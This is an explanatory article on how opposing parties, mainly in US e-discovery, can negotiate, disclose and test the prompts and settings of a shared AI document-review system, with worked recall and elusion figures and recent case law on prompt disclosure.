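# How opposing parties can jointly write the instructions of a shared AI system

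## Why opponents share one AI system, and what each must be able to trust

Parties with opposed interests sometimes have to settle a question of fact by searching or measuring something that only one of them holds. An AI system can do the searching, but neither side has much reason to accept a system that the other prepared alone. The side that holds the material could set the system up to skip anything damaging, and the side that wants the answer could have it collect far more than that side has a right to see. Both may accept a joint specification, which consists of the instructions, definitions, examples and settings that opposed parties agree an AI system will follow.

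The most familiar case is a lawsuit in which customers accuse a company of cheating them, and the emails that would prove or disprove it are on the company's servers. The law requires the company to search those emails and hand over the relevant ones. A language model can now read and sort them all, but the customers have to accept the results of their opponent's software.

In an audit, a regulator or an outside examiner checks whether a company keeps its promises, for example that its accounts are right or that an AI model it sells refuses dangerous requests. The company holds the ledgers, the logs and the model, but it will not open everything because the records contain trade secrets and customers' data. The auditor cannot simply take the company's word. An AI system could read the records or put test questions to the model. The company could prepare for the questions if it knew them beforehand,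 but it could call the test unfair if the auditor chose them alone.

The stakes are higher in treaty verification, where two rival states agree to limit a weapon or the computing power used to train AI models. Each wants proof that the other is keeping to the limit, but neither will show the other a warhead's design or a data centre's workload. An AI system could analyse sensor readings or logs on the inspected state's territory and report only whether that state is keeping to the limit. No judge has authority over the two states, and a government that distrusts the system can leave the treaty.

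In each case, one side holds the data, the other cannot examine it, and both must accept the same answer. United States litigation has the longest record of handling this problem with software, because opposing parties there have negotiated over search tools for well over a decade, with a judge available to settle disputes.

### How discovery works

In the discovery stage of a US civil lawsuit, each side must give the other the documents that bear on the dispute, including those that damage its own case. *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the exchange. A party may obtain any material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, unless it is privileged, as confidential exchanges between a client and a lawyer are. The side seeking documents, called the requesting party, describes what it wants,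 usually by category. The side holding them, called the producing party, then searches its own files for responsive documents, meaning those the requesting party is entitled to receive. A lawyer signs the response, certifying after a reasonable inquiry that it complies with the rules and serves no improper purpose. If the requesting party believes something is missing, it can ask the judge to compel production.

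In *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, a survey of search technology for lawsuits, Oard and Webber (2013) point out that this division of labour is asymmetric. The requesting party must write its request without having seen the documents, and its adversary then carries the request out. Many other legal systems avoid this problem by letting parties demand much less. A party to a German lawsuit, for example, can demand only documents that it can identify one by one.

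The federal rules therefore make the two sides confer early and draft a discovery plan. In large cases the details go into an ESI protocol, an agreement or court order on how the parties search, review and produce electronically stored information. A detailed example is the 2019 order in *In re Generic Pharmaceuticals Pricing Antitrust Litigation*, a price-fixing case against drug makers in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. Before searching, the producing party must discuss its method, and the employees and data sources it will cover, with the requesting party. If the producing party wants to use review software, the two must also discuss the vendor, the quality checks and any categories of documents it plans to leave out. Disagreements go to the court or to a court-appointed official called a discovery master.

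The same order sets a procedure for searching but expressly leaves open the scope of production and the relevance of any particular information. The meaning of "responsive" depends on the requests, the objections and the judge. A joint specification for an AI system must also define "responsive", because the system needs a definition before it can sort anything.

### From keywords to language models

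Lawyers at first treated electronic files like paper and read them one at a time. Oard and Webber cite an industry average of 50 to 60 documents an hour. At that rate, one reader would need about 17,000 to 20,000 hours to read a million documents. Lawyers then began to use keyword search, reading only the documents that software found to contain certain words. This left them fewer documents to read, but a search for "price agreement" misses an email whose author wrote "let's all hold steady".

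Technology-assisted review (TAR) replaced the word list with a classifier that learns from lawyers' labels and ranks or sorts the remaining documents. In the usual process, as *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) describes it, lawyers first label a batch of documents, the "seed set", as relevant or not. The software learns from this batch and scores every other document by its resemblance to the relevant ones. Someone then picks the score above which a document counts as relevant. In a later variant, continuous active learning, the software repeatedly selects the documents most likely to be relevant, lawyers label them, and the software learns from the new labels. This continues until few new relevant documents turn up.

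A language model needs no such training on the case. Lawyers write a prompt, the instructions that describe the dispute and what counts as responsive, and the model applies it to each document. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, a law firm's briefing, stress that a language model can itself decide whether a document is responsive, a decision that TAR usually left to a lawyer. LinkedIn disclosed that its tool was making these decisions in a case that a federal court in California ruled on in June 2026.

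The change also helps opponents who want to agree on a system. Under TAR, the working definition of "responsive" was spread across hundreds or thousands of labels. A prompt states the definition in ordinary language, so the other side's lawyers can read it and propose different wording if they are allowed to see it.

### Measuring a search

The running example is a price-fixing suit in which a group of buyers claims that a supplier agreed prices with its competitors. The buyers are the requesting party and the supplier is the producing party. The supplier holds 1,000,000 documents. Of these, 40,000 are responsive, though neither side knows how many are at the start. Suppose an AI system marks 50,000 documents as responsive and is right about 32,000 of them.

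| | Really responsive | Really not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 32,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 |
| Marked non-responsive (the null set) | 8,000 | 942,000 | 950,000 |
| Total | 40,000 | 960,000 | 1,000,000 |

Four terms describe the result:

- Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the search found: 32,000 ÷ 40,000, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of the documents marked responsive that really are responsive: 32,000 ÷ 50,000, or 64%.
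- The null set is the 950,000 documents that the system marked non-responsive.
- The elusion rate is the share of the null set that is in fact responsive: 8,000 ÷ 950,000, or about 0.8%.

Raising recall tends to lower precision. A system that marked every document responsive would reach 100% recall with 4% precision, and the buyers would receive the supplier's entire archive. The buyers care most about recall, but the supplier has good reason to care about precision, since each of the 18,000 wrongly marked documents shows the buyers something they had no right to see.

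Elusion is easy to estimate because it takes only a random sample of the null set, but it can make a poor search look good. In the example, elusion is below 1% even though the search missed one responsive document in five. Oard and Webber warn that where responsive documents are rare, a search could find none of them and still have low elusion; here, elusion for such a search would be 4%. The rate also depends on how much irrelevant material the collection contains. If the supplier added a million industry newsletters and the system correctly rejected them all, elusion would fall by more than half, to about 0.4%, but the buyers would still be missing the same 8,000 documents.

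Recall counts every document equally, so the email that proves the cartel adds no more to the score than a calendar entry. In another price-fixing case, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois treated an estimated recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but made the final judgment depend also on the number and nature of the documents the review had missed.

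All these figures depend on someone being able to say which documents are responsive, and competent readers often disagree. In June 2026 Keeling and colleagues at the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry. *Gen AI TAR*, by the legal-technology analyst Cameron, reports that a language-model tool found 88% of the responsive documents with 18 hours of one lawyer's time, while a 24-person team using TAR found 64% in 1,123 hours. Both percentages were measured against the judgements of one expert, who had read a random sample of 1,000 documents and marked 73 responsive. When the researchers showed him the model's reasoning on documents he had rejected, he changed his mind about ten and moved six more to "borderline".

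Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and dispute that the language model won. The contract lawyers on the team and the expert had different ideas of what was responsive. Of the sampled documents that either the lawyers or the expert called responsive, both called only 32% responsive. When Cormack and Grossman compared the two tools on the same task, the difference between them almost disappeared. They are not neutral about the technology, since they developed and trademarked a continuous active learning product, and that method does well in their paper. But the disagreement between the lawyers and the expert does not depend on whose software is better, and it is the most important finding for a joint specification. If lawyers can read the same request in good faith and choose such different documents, the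 definition of "responsive" is open to very different interpretations, and each side will want its own to apply.

### The two simple alternatives

*Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* (Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan, 2022) considers two ways the parties could avoid negotiating over an AI system before proposing something more elaborate.

One option is to trust the party that holds the documents. The supplier's lawyers review them and hand over what they find, which is roughly how US discovery works by default. The supplier pays for most of the work, and the buyers may exploit that by making expensive requests. The supplier's lawyers also have to do work that benefits their client's adversary. The buyers have little means of checking the review. Guha and colleagues report that courts presume a technology-assisted review (TAR) process was sound until the requesting party can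 point to a specific problem, and the best evidence of a problem is often in documents that party has never seen.

Even an honest holder can fail to hand over a third of what it owes the requesting party. In the Redgrave comparison, the human team's own quality check indicated that it had caught 100% of the responsive material, but a random sample of the whole collection put the figure at 64%. Cameron attributes the gap to reviewers who wrongly rejected documents and so trained the software to reject similar ones, an error the standard check could not detect.

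The other simple course is for the supplier to give the buyers' lawyers all 1,000,000 documents to search themselves. The supplier could then not hide a document by calling it non-responsive. But the lawyers would also receive 960,000 documents that have nothing to do with the case, including product plans and the terms the supplier gives other customers. A court can order the lawyers to keep the documents confidential, and the supplier can demand the return of privileged papers. But Oard and Webber, citing research on hindsight bias, doubt that lawyers who have read the other side's confidential advice can go back to thinking as they did before.

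Both problems are worse outside the courtroom. A company that gave an auditor a full copy of its model would risk losing its most valuable asset, and a state that opened its warheads to a rival's inspectors would reveal the designs it most wants to protect. But if the auditor and the rival state took the holder's word instead, the auditor would have nothing to certify and the rival state would have no verification.

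A shared system offers a middle course. It reads everything, but the requesting side sees only what the agreed instructions select. Dong and colleagues add a trusted third party to handle the documents, so neither opponent has to rely on the other. Any such arrangement still depends on both sides believing the result.

### Four points of failure

That belief can fail at four points: the instructions, the inputs, the run and the output.

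**Tilted instructions.** Suppose that the prompt in the price-fixing suit defines a responsive document as one that "records an agreement with a competitor on prices". The system may then follow its instructions exactly and still leave out an email in which a sales manager merely passes on a competitor's planned increase. The buyers can tilt the wording too, by asking for "any document that mentions a competitor", which would take in much of the supplier's commercial strategy. With TAR, the tilt can enter through the examples. Guha and colleagues describe a seed set without any emails from a particular mailing list, after which the software may never recognise relevant emails from that list. They also note that when a producing party trains one model on two requests at once, documents on the more common topic can drown out those on the rarer one.

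**The system can classify only the documents it receives.** Producing parties often begin by pre-culling, or removing documents before the AI system processes them, for example with search terms. Suppose the supplier uses search terms that cut the collection to 300,000 documents and discard 10,000 of the 40,000 responsive ones. If the system then finds 80% of the remaining 30,000, it finds 24,000. The supplier can truthfully report 80% recall for the documents it searched, although the buyers receive only 60% of all the responsive documents. Checking only the smaller collection will not reveal the difference, and the protocol in the broiler chicken case rested on the assumption that the parties had already established that the collection was complete. Oard and Webber list accidental and deliberate ways for documents to go missing at this stage. For example, nobody may think to include an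 employee who was copied in on an important email, or someone may disguise a document as a system file. Guha and colleagues add that a party could alter a document so that the classifier consistently misclassifies it.

**The supplier may not run the system as agreed.** Even if the two sides settle every word of the prompt, the supplier runs the system on its own computers. It could use another version of the model, add a sentence to the prompt, stop a TAR process early, or change a cut-off. The language-model tool in the Redgrave comparison sorted documents into grades, and it reached 88% recall only because the researchers counted the "marginal" grade as responsive. A supplier that agreed to include that grade and then quietly dropped it would deliver fewer documents under an unchanged prompt. The most awkward case is selective compliance, in which the supplier follows the agreed instructions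 where they are harmless and departs from them where they would hurt its side. It could run the agreed prompt on 990,000 documents and a narrower one on the files of the three executives who met the competitors, and most spot checks would find nothing wrong.

**Altered or withheld output.** Someone usually decides which of the system's results to pass on to the requesting party. Some removals are legitimate, especially those for privilege, which the producing party must disclose and justify, but others are harder to judge. Cormack and Grossman's figures show that many relevant documents can be lost at this step without any bad faith. In the Redgrave comparison, the TAR software found 97% of the documents that the expert considered responsive, but only 64% were left after the contract lawyers removed those they considered non-responsive. To address this, the generic drugs protocol requires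 the producing party to disclose in advance whether it will hand over everything that meets the search criteria, apart from privileged material, or review the results again first. In an arms-control inspection, the equivalent risk is that the host state changes the machine's verdict before the inspector reads it.

The buyers must be able to trust every step, because getting one right doesn't protect the next. A fair prompt does little for them if the supplier has already removed the decisive emails, and neither does a complete collection if someone edits the results afterwards. The supplier worries that the system or its operator will show the buyers more than the two sides agreed.

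## Negotiating and disclosing the instructions in litigation

In July 2026 the two sides in a copyright lawsuit, *James v. Cerebras Systems*, agreed that if either used AI to select documents, it would show the other every prompt. The rule is part of their protocol for electronically stored information (ESI), which a magistrate judge in the Northern District of California entered as an order on July 7. Twigger, who discusses the protocol in *The First Stipulated ESI Protocol For Generative AI Review*, an episode of a podcast for discovery lawyers, knows of no earlier agreement with rules for generative AI separate from those for technology-assisted review (TAR).

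The plaintiffs are authors who allege that Cerebras, better known for making AI chips, trained a family of language models on a dataset containing pirated books. The firm that defends Cerebras also defends OpenAI in similar suits, so its lawyers had already fought over discovery of this kind.

The protocol allows a producing party to narrow its documents with search terms, technology-assisted review (TAR) or AI, and sets separate rules for each. It defines AI broadly to include language models, deep-learning classifiers, tools that group similar documents, and tools that redact or summarise. This makes it hard for a party to avoid the rules by relabelling its software. A party that chooses AI must tell its opponent and serve an "AI review protocol" covering every item listed in the order's fourth appendix.

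### What each clause lets the requesting party detect

The list is easiest to follow in the price-fixing example, where the supplier would have to serve such a document on the buyers.

The supplier would have to name each model, its version and the place where it runs, such as a private cloud. The buyers could then look up the model's known weaknesses, or run the disclosed prompt on documents they already hold and see whether it misses obviously relevant ones. They could also object if the version changed halfway through the review. Twigger points out that commercial tools update so often that a party might have to record a new version almost daily. The supplier would also have to state that the e-discovery industry generally accepts its system as reasonably reliable. That statement would be of little use to the buyers, because although lawyers have tested TAR in court for over a decade,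 nobody has settled what general acceptance means for a language-model tool that may be six months old.

eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* describes another clause, on pre-culling, which requires the supplier to disclose how it chose the documents that the AI would process, including any search terms, date limits, choice of employees and removal of near-duplicates. If the supplier plans to apply search terms before the AI, it must say so in advance and discuss the plan with the buyers. It must also compare the number of documents found with and without the search terms, and let the buyers sample what the terms removed. Suppose again that the search terms discard 700,000 documents, 10,000 of them responsive. A random sample of 2,400 discarded documents would contain about 34 responsive ones. The buyers could read those and see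 which words the search terms lacked.

Some files never reach the AI because it cannot process them well. The supplier must list the types it left out, such as images, spreadsheets, recordings, poor scans and documents in unsupported languages, and explain who or what reviewed them instead. In a price-fixing case, a spreadsheet of a competitor's future prices could matter more than any email. Sampling the documents that the AI rejected would not reveal the missing spreadsheet, because the AI never received it.

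The clause on prompts is the strictest. The supplier must disclose "all Prompts, templates, instruction sets, or parameter configurations" that guide the AI. If it later changes a prompt, it must send the buyers a redline (a copy with the changes marked) within three business days. The buyers can check whether the supplier's definition of "responsive" is narrower than their request or omits a topic. They would also see from the redlines if the supplier had narrowed a prompt from selecting emails that "discuss competitors' prices" to selecting emails that "record an agreement on prices".

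The supplier doesn't have to send redlines until it serves its AI review protocol, so it can test earlier drafts without sending a redline of each. But it must report how many times it adjusted the prompts during the review and how the results changed. The buyers could then question an edit that halved the number of responsive documents.

Many tools give each document a score or grade, and someone must then decide which documents to hand over, so the prompt alone does not determine what the buyers get. The supplier therefore also has to disclose its cut-offs, the spread of scores from the first run and the number of documents in each category. These figures show the buyers whether thousands of documents scored just below the cut-off, or whether the supplier excluded every document with a particular grade, such as "marginal" in the Redgrave comparison.

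The supplier must also say who supervised the review, how many documents people read and what they checked. A person has to confirm every decision to withhold a document as privileged, and the checks must cover invented content, summaries that leave out too much and misclassification. If the AI marked 50,000 documents responsive and the buyers received 30,000, they can ask who removed the rest and why.

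For validation, the supplier draws a random sample of the documents that the AI rejected. The sample must be large enough for a 95% confidence level with a margin of error of plus or minus 2 percentage points. The usual formula, which assumes the least favourable case of a 50% rate, gives

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,400 documents.

Twigger notes that many TAR reviews use a margin of 5 points, which requires about 385 documents. The Cerebras parties agreed to read roughly six times as many. The supplier must report recall, precision, elusion and richness, which is the share of responsive documents in the collection. If elusion exceeds 3%, the two sides must confer and correct the problem, though in the running example that limit would allow 28,500 missed documents. Validation can expose a prompt that seems fair but performs badly. However, if the supplier's lawyers label the sample, they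 will probably apply the same reading of "responsive" that shaped the prompt.

Finally, the supplier must keep its prompt logs and configuration records, and it may not send document content to an outside model without written agreement. The restriction on outside models mainly protects the supplier and anyone whose data is in its files. The logs matter to the buyers because a court that suspected cheating could compare them with the prompts the supplier disclosed.

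The buyers do not watch the run, so without such an inspection they depend on what the supplier tells them. A supplier that complied selectively could still serve paperwork that looked accurate. The protocol relies on punishment to deter this. It holds the lawyers responsible for the accuracy and completeness of what they produce, and because it is a court order, a judge can sanction violations. The protocol is much better suited to catching careless mistakes and one-sided wording than deliberate fraud.

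When Twigger first read the protocol, she thought no client of hers should agree to it. Her best guess is that Cerebras agreed because OpenAI had fought similar demands in court, lost most of the fights and had to disclose the information anyway. A detailed agreement at the start may have looked cheaper. The agreement still requires specialist vendors, large samples and quick paperwork, which Twigger thinks only well-funded parties can manage.

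### What happens without an agreement

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure did not require the Cerebras parties to disclose their prompts or error rates. Without an agreement, the producing party ordinarily chooses its own method. The best-known statement of this default is Principle 6 of the Sedona Principles, guidelines written by a group of judges and lawyers called the Sedona Conference. Under that principle, the party that holds the documents is best placed to decide how to preserve and produce them because it knows its own files and systems.

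Judges may apply the principle even when they think another method is better, as in *Hyles v. New York City* (2016). An employee suing the city for discrimination wanted it to use TAR, but the city preferred keyword search. Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck, one of the judiciary's most prominent supporters of TAR, thought it was the better tool but refused to impose it. He held that the city was entitled to choose a reasonable method even if a better one existed, and that the employee could complain later if the results proved inadequate.

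New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) describes a court applying the same default to generative AI. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, the judge refused to make LinkedIn disclose its error figures because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific failure. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) concludes that a requesting party should bargain for such information when the two sides draft the ESI protocol, because it will struggle to obtain it later. That advice only helps a party with something to offer in return. In a suit between a few individuals and a large company, the company holds almost all the documents, so it gains little from a promise of mutual disclosure, which places little burden on the individuals.

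Courts had a similar argument about transparency when TAR was new. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), the first US decision to approve the technology, the defendant offered to show the plaintiffs the documents that its lawyers had used to train the software, including the non-responsive ones. Peck, who also judged that case, welcomed the openness as an answer to worries about a "black box". Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, he treated a party's right to use TAR as settled law, but wrote that "where the parties do not agree to transparency, the decisions are split". The parties before him had agreed to share their training documents, so he did not have to decide the question. He also pointed to ways of checking a review without seeing how lawyers had trained the software, such as estimating recall at the end.

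The split has lasted. Berman and colleagues note that another New York court described the split in much the same terms in 2017. They also note that in July 2026 a California court made Uber give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of the training documents that Uber's reviewers had marked non-responsive.

The older decisions about TAR apply only partly to prompts. To reveal how it trained a TAR system, a party had to hand over non-responsive documents that its opponent otherwise had no right to see. A prompt is safer to share because it need not contain any of the client's documents, but it exposes the lawyers' thinking more directly than a seed set does. Lawyers who resist disclosing prompts therefore rely mostly on work-product protection, which covers their preparation for a case.

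### The argument over prompts

Requesting parties compare a prompt to a list of search terms. Opposing lawyers have exchanged and negotiated such lists for years. The Cerebras protocol allows each party 20 search terms per custodian (a person whose files are searched) and requires reports of how many documents the terms find. Suppose the supplier in the price-fixing case planned to search for "competitor" within ten words of "price". The buyers could expect to see that search and ask for "rival" as well. If the supplier instead prompts a language model to find discussions of competitors' prices, the prompt serves the same purpose as the search. It would be odd if the buyers lost their chance to object because the supplier chose a more powerful tool, especially since a small qualification in a prompt can exclude a whole class of documents.

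Producing parties answer that a prompt is attorney work product, which is material that lawyers prepare for litigation and that their opponents ordinarily may not see. US law gives the strongest protection to material that reveals a lawyer's opinions about the case. Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) reports that courts have applied this protection to prompts, first in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024) and then in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (N.D. Cal. 2025). In *Concord*, Anthropic asked the court to make the music publishers suing it reveal undisclosed prompts, outputs and settings. The court treated the investigative prompts that the publishers' lawyers had written as protected.

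Ordinary document review offers a closer precedent. Before a team of lawyers starts reading, a senior lawyer usually writes them a memo explaining the dispute and what to look for. Berman and colleagues observe that such memos are generally protected and that a detailed prompt can closely resemble one. Courts have not yet decided whether the same protection covers prompts. Berman and colleagues advise lawyers to label prompts as work product and to be careful about describing them in court, since a description could lead to a claim that the lawyers had given up the protection. eDiscovery Today expressed surprise that the Cerebras parties did not make the same argument for protection.

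Lawyers can reasonably worry that disclosing their prompt would reveal what they think about the case. A supplier's lawyers might add, "Treat any message about the Hamburg trade fair as responsive, even if it does not mention prices." The sentence would improve the search, but the buyers would also learn from it that the supplier's lawyers think something happened in Hamburg.

However, the lawyers in the precedents, *Tremblay* and *Concord*, were using prompts to investigate their opponents' AI models. Those prompts showed which lines of attack the lawyers were exploring, whereas a review prompt determines which documents the opponent will receive. Twigger recognises this difference but adds that lawyers have traditionally kept their method of selecting documents confidential too. Still, much of a review prompt must restate the requesting party's own requests and any limits the producing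 party has openly placed on them. A lawyer who interprets those requests more narrowly than the other side expects has a weak claim to keep the interpretation secret, since the rules already require a party that objects to part of a request to say so.

The supplier could reduce this conflict by using separate prompts. It would disclose the prompt that defines "responsive" and keep private any prompt that its lawyers use to find evidence for their own defence. Some conflict would remain, because background such as the trade-fair instruction may help the model classify documents correctly. If the lawyers leave it out of the disclosed prompt to protect their strategy, the buyers may receive fewer of the documents they are owed.

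The Cerebras protocol makes an exception for genuinely proprietary prompts. A party may withhold one, but it must record that it has done so and let the opposing lawyers inspect the prompt without showing it to their client. This works well for a software vendor that wants to keep a template from competitors, but it doesn't help a lawyer who fears revealing strategy, because the opposing lawyers could still learn that strategy from the prompt and use it.

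Producing parties also object that working on prompts with an opponent would use up the time that AI saves. Lawyers develop a prompt by running it on a few hundred documents, reading the mistakes, changing a sentence and running it again. The language-model review in the Redgrave comparison took 18 hours of a lawyer's time. If each change needed the other side's consent, a single exchange of letters could take longer than that. Twigger warns that even the three-day rule in *Cerebras* could become a "nightmare" unless a legal team plans its process well beforehand.

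The objection is strong against a duty to get consent for every edit, but much weaker against a duty to disclose. Under the Cerebras rule, the supplier can use a revised prompt at once and send the redline afterwards. If the buyers object, it may have to run the review again, but repeating a machine review usually costs far less than having a team reread the documents. So the case for disclosing the final definition of "responsive", and later changes to it, is stronger than the case against. The case for protecting private drafts and notes on strategy is much stronger.

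### An expert's prompts: Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell

A court in Connecticut has ordered a party to disclose prompts over its objection, but the prompts belonged to an expert witness's team. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell companies over the flood and storm risks at a fuel terminal in New Haven. It hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, to write an expert report. Her research assistant, the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search documents from the litigation.

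Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) gives the sequence of events. In August 2024 the two sides agreed by email on which expert materials they would exchange, without mentioning AI. Kaurov ran the searches between March and July 2025, and Oreskes served her report on May 1. In August 2025 the foundation told Shell that the team had used GPT-4o to filter documents and had not stored its experimental prompts. Oreskes testified the next month that she had used AI "as a sieve" to find documents that might be relevant to a particular question, and Shell then demanded the prompts.

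On May 18, 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the foundation to disclose any prompts or queries that Oreskes or her team had used in producing the report. He reasoned that an opponent may examine an expert's methods, and that the prompts were part of Oreskes's method because her team had used AI to narrow down the documents for her analysis. According to the law firm Dechert, the foundation had argued that it had nothing more to hand over because the team had used "search terms" and not "prompts". Farrish rejected this because Kaurov had used the word "prompts" in a sworn declaration. If no prompts existed, the foundation would have to swear to that and would risk sanctions if the statement proved false. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) describes the order as apparently the first of its kind from a federal court.

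The foundation appealed to the district judge, Vernon Oliver, who suspended the order on June 3 while he considered the objections. On November 20 he rejected all of them, lifted the suspension and gave the foundation until December 18, 2026 to comply. He also added a second legal ground for the order. The federal rules require an expert's report to include the basis and reasons for each opinion, and Oliver held that prompts used to choose the expert's documents are part of that basis. This goes further than Farrish's reasoning, because a party has to request material about an expert's methods, while the report must include the basis for each opinion even if no one asks. Other federal courts are free to disagree with the ruling.

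The foundation may not be able to comply fully, because nobody kept a complete record of the prompts. The Cerebras protocol avoids that problem by requiring parties to keep their prompt logs from the start, since they can't disclose prompts they haven't saved.

### Why courts may treat experts and reviewing lawyers differently

The ruling does not mean that lawyers who use AI to review documents must hand over their prompts. Arnold & Porter's survey of recent decisions finds that the outcome depends more on who wrote a prompt, and for what purpose, than on the technology. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), for example, a judge gave no protection to documents that a criminal defendant had created with a public chatbot without direction from a lawyer. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided the same month, another judge protected the AI-assisted preparation of a plaintiff representing herself.

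An expert asks the court to rely on her opinion, so the other side must be able to test how she reached it, both in cross-examination and when arguing that the court should exclude her opinion because her method is unreliable. Best Law Firms' *Are Your Expert’s AI Prompts Discoverable?* points out that an opponent who cannot see what went into the AI system cannot test whether the expert overlooked important information. By contrast, a lawyer who selects documents for production does not testify about them. The documents become the evidence, and the law protects the lawyer's thinking much more than a testifying expert's method.

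These are good legal reasons, but they leave the buyers in the price-fixing case, who need to see the prompts more than Shell does, with a weaker right to see them. Oreskes's team searched documents that the Shell companies had produced. Shell already has those documents, so with the prompts it could repeat the search and look for anything that contradicts her conclusions. The buyers do not have the 950,000 documents that the supplier's AI rejected, so they have fewer ways to discover that a prompt was too narrow, and they may never see the prompt unless the supplier agrees. A court could require some disclosure of review prompts, or it could leave them protected and give the buyers a sample of the rejected documents, which would reveal less about the lawyers' thinking.

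### Disclosing a prompt is different from writing it together

In nearly all current practice, parties go no further than disclosing their instructions. The Cerebras parties jointly wrote the rules for using AI, but the party that holds the documents writes its own prompts and then shows them to its opponent. Neither Twigger nor eDiscovery Today describes any right for the other side to approve or rewrite them. The Connecticut ruling is even further from joint authorship, because Shell will see any surviving prompts more than a year after Kaurov used them.

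When opposing lawyers negotiate search terms, each side can propose words and object to the other's choices before the search begins. In *Da Silva Moore*, the plaintiffs could also dispute the labels that the defendant's lawyers had given to training documents. A jointly written prompt would extend this practice to the full definition of "responsive". The buyers could ask for a sentence that covers a competitor's planned price rise, the supplier could ask for one that excludes public price lists, and a judge or discovery master could settle any remaining disputes.

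Both sides would take on new risks. The supplier would lose some control over the review and might reveal its concerns by objecting to particular sentences. In return, it would gain protection against later complaints, because the buyers could hardly attack wording they had helped to write. That protection is a risk for the buyers, who would be accepting a definition before reading the documents, when they do not yet know what words the supplier's staff used or which kinds of message matter. The supplier, however, could test each proposed sentence on its own files to learn in advance how many documents the sentence would add or remove.

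A fair bargain would need to reduce that advantage. The supplier could test each side's proposed wording on the same random sample of documents, remove the privileged ones, and show the buyers' lawyers those on which the results differ. The two sides could also agree that the buyers may reopen the definition if the first documents they receive reveal a code word or a topic that nobody had mentioned. The three-day redline rule could then govern small edits, and changes to the definition would need both sides' consent.

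## How the wording of instructions can favour one side

A prompt can look like a fair summary of a request and still cause a language model to miss most of the documents the requesting party is owed. Suppose the buyers in the price-fixing case have asked for all documents concerning contact or coordination with competitors on prices, and the supplier has not objected. Each side then proposes an instruction for the model, and a judge could find either one reasonable. The supplier proposes: "Mark a document responsive if it refers to an agreement with a competitor on prices." The buyers propose: "Mark a document responsive if it contains any communication about competitors' prices."

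### What two plausible prompts would miss

Imagine that the 40,000 responsive documents fall into five kinds, and that the model applies each prompt literally.

| Kind of document | Number | "Agreement" prompt | "Competitors' prices" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that mention an understanding with a competitor on prices | 9,000 | finds | finds |
| Messages that pass on a competitor's unpublished prices | 13,000 | misses | finds |
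| Internal pricing decisions that follow such contacts but name no competitor | 8,000 | misses | misses |
| Invitations, travel claims and calendar entries for meetings with competitors | 6,000 | misses | misses |
| Hints and code words | 4,000 | misses | misses |
| Total found | | 9,000 | 22,000 |

With the supplier's prompt, the model's recall is only 22.5%, even though it follows the prompt perfectly. People who fix prices seldom write that they have agreed to do so, and the model reads one document at a time. One manager may report that a rival will raise its prices in March, a second may order a 5% rise from 1 March, and a third may book dinner for the two companies' sales directors. None of these messages mentions an agreement, but a lawyer who read all three would suspect one.

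The buyers' prompt has better recall, at 55%. It would still miss the second manager's order, which names no competitor, and the dinner booking, which does not mention prices. It would also collect many documents that the buyers have no right to see, such as analysts' reports, press cuttings and emails in which customers quote a rival's cheaper offer. If there were 60,000 of these, precision would be 22,000 ÷ 82,000, or about 27%.

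Each side therefore has good reason to object to the other's wording, but arguing about it could distract them from the last three kinds of document, which neither prompt covers. Handing over everything that either prompt selects would still leave out 18,000 responsive documents. The usual statistics would give little cause for alarm either. If the supplier's prompt also selected 2,000 irrelevant documents, such as lawful supply contracts with rival firms, its elusion rate would be 31,000 ÷ 989,000, or 3.1%, barely above the 3% at which the Cerebras protocol requires the parties to confer.

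### Smaller clauses with large effects

Lawyers often add sample documents to a prompt to show what they mean. If every responsive sample says something like "we agreed 5% with them on Tuesday", the model may reject documents that are less explicit. Samples of non-responsive documents can do more damage. For example, the supplier could offer an industry newsletter that reports a rival's price rise. The non-responsive label would be correct, but the model might then also reject a sales manager's email that reported the same rise a month before the rival announced it.

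Most prompts also need a rule for doubtful cases. Suppose the model is unsure about 50,000 documents, of which 6,000 are responsive. If the rule is "If in doubt, mark non-responsive", the buyers miss those 6,000 documents, which lowers recall by 15 percentage points. Under the opposite rule, they receive all 6,000, along with 44,000 documents they should not have.

Where the tool gives each document a score, the cut-off has the same effect as a rule for doubtful cases. The parties can't judge a cut-off of 0.7 until they know how the model uses the scale. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) put 138 questions about insurance cover to 15 models and recorded the probability each model gave to the answer "covered". GPT-4's figures ran from 0 to 1, while those of a small model, Ministral-8B, all lay between about 0.2 and 0.6. A cut-off of 0.7 would have selected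 some cases with GPT-4 and none with Ministral.

An exclusion can undo a broad definition. The supplier might accept the buyers' wording but add "except routine market monitoring". Every sales team watches its rivals' prices, so this would prevent thousands of irrelevant reports. But it could also stop the model from reporting a price list that a manager got from a rival's sales director, because the manager might well file it under "market intelligence" and the model might have nothing else to go by. An exception for published prices would be much safer for the buyers.

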